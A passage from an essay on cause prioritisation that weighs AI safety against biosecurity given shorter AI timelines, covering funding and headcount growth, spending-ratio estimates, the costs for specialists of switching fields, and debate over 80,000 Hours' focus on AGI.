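In the pessimistic version of the argument, nothing else matters because misaligned AI will kill everyone. The authors point out that a full-scale nuclear war would also undo most other achievements, yet few people conclude that everyone should work on preventing one. The argument's strength depends on the probability of catastrophe. Work against pandemics keeps about 90 percent of its value if AI has a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future, but only about 10 percent if the chance is 90 percent. Someone who is very pessimistic about AI can therefore conclude that nothing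 else matters, but expecting a catastrophe sooner hardly supports that conclusion, since even one in 2060 would undo most of what a longtermist hopes to achieve by preventing a pandemic.

The remaining version says that AI will change the world so unpredictably that plans made today will soon be worthless, so people should save their resources until things settle down. Clatterbuck and her co-author answer that a field that stops work loses its experts and then has nobody to help when the changes come. They add that unpredictable change would also ruin many plans for making AI safe. They recall that in 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell expected the century to end in human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government, unless something unforeseeable happened. None of these happened, and earlier progress in diplomacy, treaties and conventional weapons still mattered even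 in the areas that nuclear weapons disrupted most.

All three versions assume that everything valuable in the future depends on how AI turns out, and that only direct work on AI can improve the outcome. But other work can help too. For example, systems that detect new pathogens and agreements that let governments respond together could be useful in an emergency caused by AI.

Commenters objected that the authors had refuted a much stronger claim than the one needed to justify prioritising AI. Work on pandemics can remain as useful as before and still do less good than work on AI. Clatterbuck accepted that someone who thinks AI always outweighs other causes doesn't need to ask her question, but she doubted that it always does. Assessing the value of whole causes was too large for the project, so the authors had asked a more manageable question.

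The commenters were right that showing biosecurity has some value doesn't establish that the next dollar should go there. One also worried that the analysis would make it easy for people to adjust their existing work slightly and never ask whether they could do much more good elsewhere.

A more moderate proposal in the same discussion was that AI cuts the value of other work by 50 to 90 percent. On 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scale, that would lower a cause's score by 0.6 to 2 points, enough to change many rankings. Clatterbuck and her co-author didn't want to adopt a milder general rule either, because AI can also make a project more valuable. Restricting the sale of ingredients for biological weapons, for instance, has limited value while few people know how to make the weapons, but matters much more if AI supplies that knowledge. The commenter who had pressed them hardest thought such cases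 were rare. That may be true of most causes, but biosecurity seems the most likely exception.

### AI safety is less neglected than it was

ChatGPT shortened many people's AI timelines, but it also drew money and staff into AI safety. As more money and staff arrive, further additions become less valuable, so a comparison between AI and other risks should account for both effects.

Coefficient Giving expects to commit almost three times as much to AI in 2026 as in 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online guide to the field's funders, predicts large increases from others too, and reports that Longview has already tripled its giving. According to a table of funders from Manifund, a grantmaking platform, four of the larger funders (Macroscopic, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences) will together increase their giving from about $90 million to about $224 million.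 The table also lists $100 million from the Astralis Foundation and $45 million from Lightcone Commons, which gave nothing the year before. Some of this money may be counted twice, because funders also give to one another.

Much more funding could follow. Anthropic's founders, staff and investors have pledged or intend to donate between $100 billion and $200 billion, by one estimate, though the founders' pledges aren't legally binding and only part of the money would go to AI safety.

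The number of people working on AI safety has also grown. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that it rose from the equivalent of about 400 full-time staff in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. Technical staff roughly doubled to 600, while staff in policy, advocacy and similar work rose from 100 to 500. Longtermists didn't have to pay about an eighth of the 2025 staff, who worked for three government bodies founded in 2023 or 2024: the UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

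These headcounts are rough. The analysis counts staff at organizations it could identify as working on AI safety, so it misses many academics who do similar research under another name. It probably overcounts staff at some broader institutes. A member of one in Cambridge, listed with 25 staff, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

If each doubling of work adds the same amount to the chance of success, each new person adds a little over a third as much once a field has grown from 400 people to 1,100. Likewise, tripling the money cuts the value of the next dollar by two thirds. Shorter timelines don't easily make up for these losses. Cotra's revision of her timelines raised the value of AI work by 2.3-fold at most, and probably by less than 1.5-fold.

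But the need for safety work has also grown. One reader of the headcount analysis noted that OpenAI alone had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and guessed that research on making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year, compared with 21 percent for the technical safety workforce. Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If each new model requires new safety work, AI safety may be as neglected relative to the size of the problem as it was in 2022, even with nearly three times as many people.

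The same curve gives a rough test of how far the largest funder should have shifted towards AI. If doubling the work removes the same share of the risk in AI as in biosecurity, the best ratio of AI to biosecurity spending equals the ratio of the two risks. Ord's 2020 estimates of 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics give a ratio of 3. Shorter timelines raise this ratio by the same factor as they raise the value of AI work.

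| | AI money ÷ biosecurity money |
|---|---|
| Best ratio with Ord's 2020 risks and no change in dates | 3.0 |
| With Cotra's new dates, if today's work helps equally whenever AI arrives | at most 3.8 |
| With Cotra's new dates, if it helps three times as much against AI that arrives by 2036 | 4.2 to 4.5 |
| Actual ratio in 2019, all effective altruist donors | 1.0 |
| Actual ratio in 2025, Coefficient Giving | 5.4 |

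On these assumptions, donors should have tripled AI funding relative to biosecurity in 2019, even if forecasts had never changed. Shorter timelines justify a further increase of up to 50%. The 2025 ratio of AI to biosecurity funding is somewhat higher still, but the inputs are too uncertain for the difference to mean much. With Ord's margin of error alone, a factor of three on each risk, the best ratio could be anywhere from a third to 27.

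The result also depends on how AI affects pandemic risk. If AI doubles that risk by making dangerous knowledge easier to access, and nothing else changes, the best ratio falls to between 1.9 and 2.3, lower than it was before timelines shortened. The ratio should be lower still if the next biosecurity project reduces pandemic risk by a larger share than the next AI project reduces AI risk, as Cotra suspected when she advised generalists to switch to biosecurity. The calculation also leaves out governments and other donors, although their spending reduces the value of the next dollar just as much.

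### A nearer date can make it harder to switch

A funder can move uncommitted money between causes with a few decisions, but a virologist can't become an AI researcher as quickly. Suppose that switching takes a specialist *r* years of retraining, and that afterwards they work *k* times as productively in AI as someone already established there. If AI arrives in *H* years, and their work in either field counts only until then, switching is worthwhile when

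value of an AI specialist's year ÷ value of a biosecurity specialist's year > *H* ÷ [*k* × (*H* − *r*)]

With two years of retraining and half the productivity (both invented), the results are:

| Years until AI arrives | How many times more valuable AI work must be |
|---|---|
| 12 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 6.0 |
| 2 | Switching never pays |

Shorter AI timelines can strengthen the case for some biosecurity specialists to stay in their field, because retraining would take up more of the time left. New graduates need training whichever field they choose, so if the training takes equally long, AI work only has to be slightly more valuable to be the better choice. Specialists can also avoid most of the retraining by working where the two fields overlap, for example on preventing people from using AI models to build pathogens.

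Commenters made a similar point when 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on AGI. One thought that its reasons, such as the likely number of new jobs in AI safety, had little bearing on people already doing good work in another field, and that such people were not its main audience anyway. Another argued that if transformative AI is five years away, experts in nuclear and biological risks need to do their most effective work now, whether or not they believe the forecast. 80,000 Hours mostly agreed. It told readers that not everyone who wants a high-impact career should work on AI, and on its job board it still treats pandemic preparedness as relevant to a world with AGI.

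The larger effect on biosecurity may be that fewer people enter the field. In 2024, about 12 of the 38 episodes on 80,000 Hours' main podcast feed were about AI. After the announcement, the organisation expected about 80 percent of new episodes to be about AI. Students are now less likely to hear an interview, such as one with a vaccine researcher, that might have led them to choose biosecurity. Any resulting shortage of experienced staff would appear only years later.

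### Planning for the possibility that AI arrives late

If AGI doesn't arrive until 2045, some of the moves toward AI will be easy to undo, since a foundation can change next year's budget. It will take longer to rebuild a research group that has closed or replace specialists who left for lack of funding. A later arrival also leaves more time for pandemics to happen.

Critics of 80,000 Hours thought its reputation would be especially hard to replace. It had spent thirteen years becoming the place where people who wanted to do good but hadn't chosen a cause went for career advice. One donor who had come to favour AI wrote that he would have skipped a site about AI careers when he first looked for advice. Others were less worried, because Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers already gave advice on other causes and could expand. One of them suggested that 80,000 Hours should make its new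 focus obvious in its branding, so that other organizations could see the gap and fill it.

80,000 Hours accepted that its reputation might suffer if AI progress turned out to be slow, but it thought it had to act on what it believed. Slow progress would probably be good for the world even while reducing the organisation's influence. Waiting for certainty also has a downside that may be irreversible, because if AGI arrives in 2030, it will be too late to do the safety work that should have been done in 2026.

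One reader therefore proposed that 80,000 Hours commit in advance to conditions for returning to its wider focus. For example, it could promise to return if investment in AI fell below a stated amount, or if models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. This would reassure people in other causes that the focus on AI wasn't permanent. It would also make it harder for staff to find new reasons for the strategy once the original ones had failed.

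80,000 Hours had already said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, such as new information about the likely course of AI, but its announcement gave no figures. When it later kept the strategy despite expecting AGI to take somewhat longer, outsiders had no published standard for judging that decision.

The suggested conditions also have problems. A test that nobody can fail before 2030 gives no guidance until then. Investment could collapse because companies had borrowed too much, even while the technology kept improving. Benchmarks can mislead in the other direction. The best score on FrontierMath rose about twentyfold during 2025, yet AGI had not arrived. Passing such a test would have kept the strategy in place without showing much about when AGI would arrive.

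A condition based on a forecast would be closer to the reason for the change. But if staff make the forecast, they can adjust it to avoid triggering the condition. An outside forecast, such as the Metaculus median for general AI, would prevent that. However, that median has recently moved by years in both directions, so any commitment based on it would need to specify how long a shift in the median must last before anyone acts on it.
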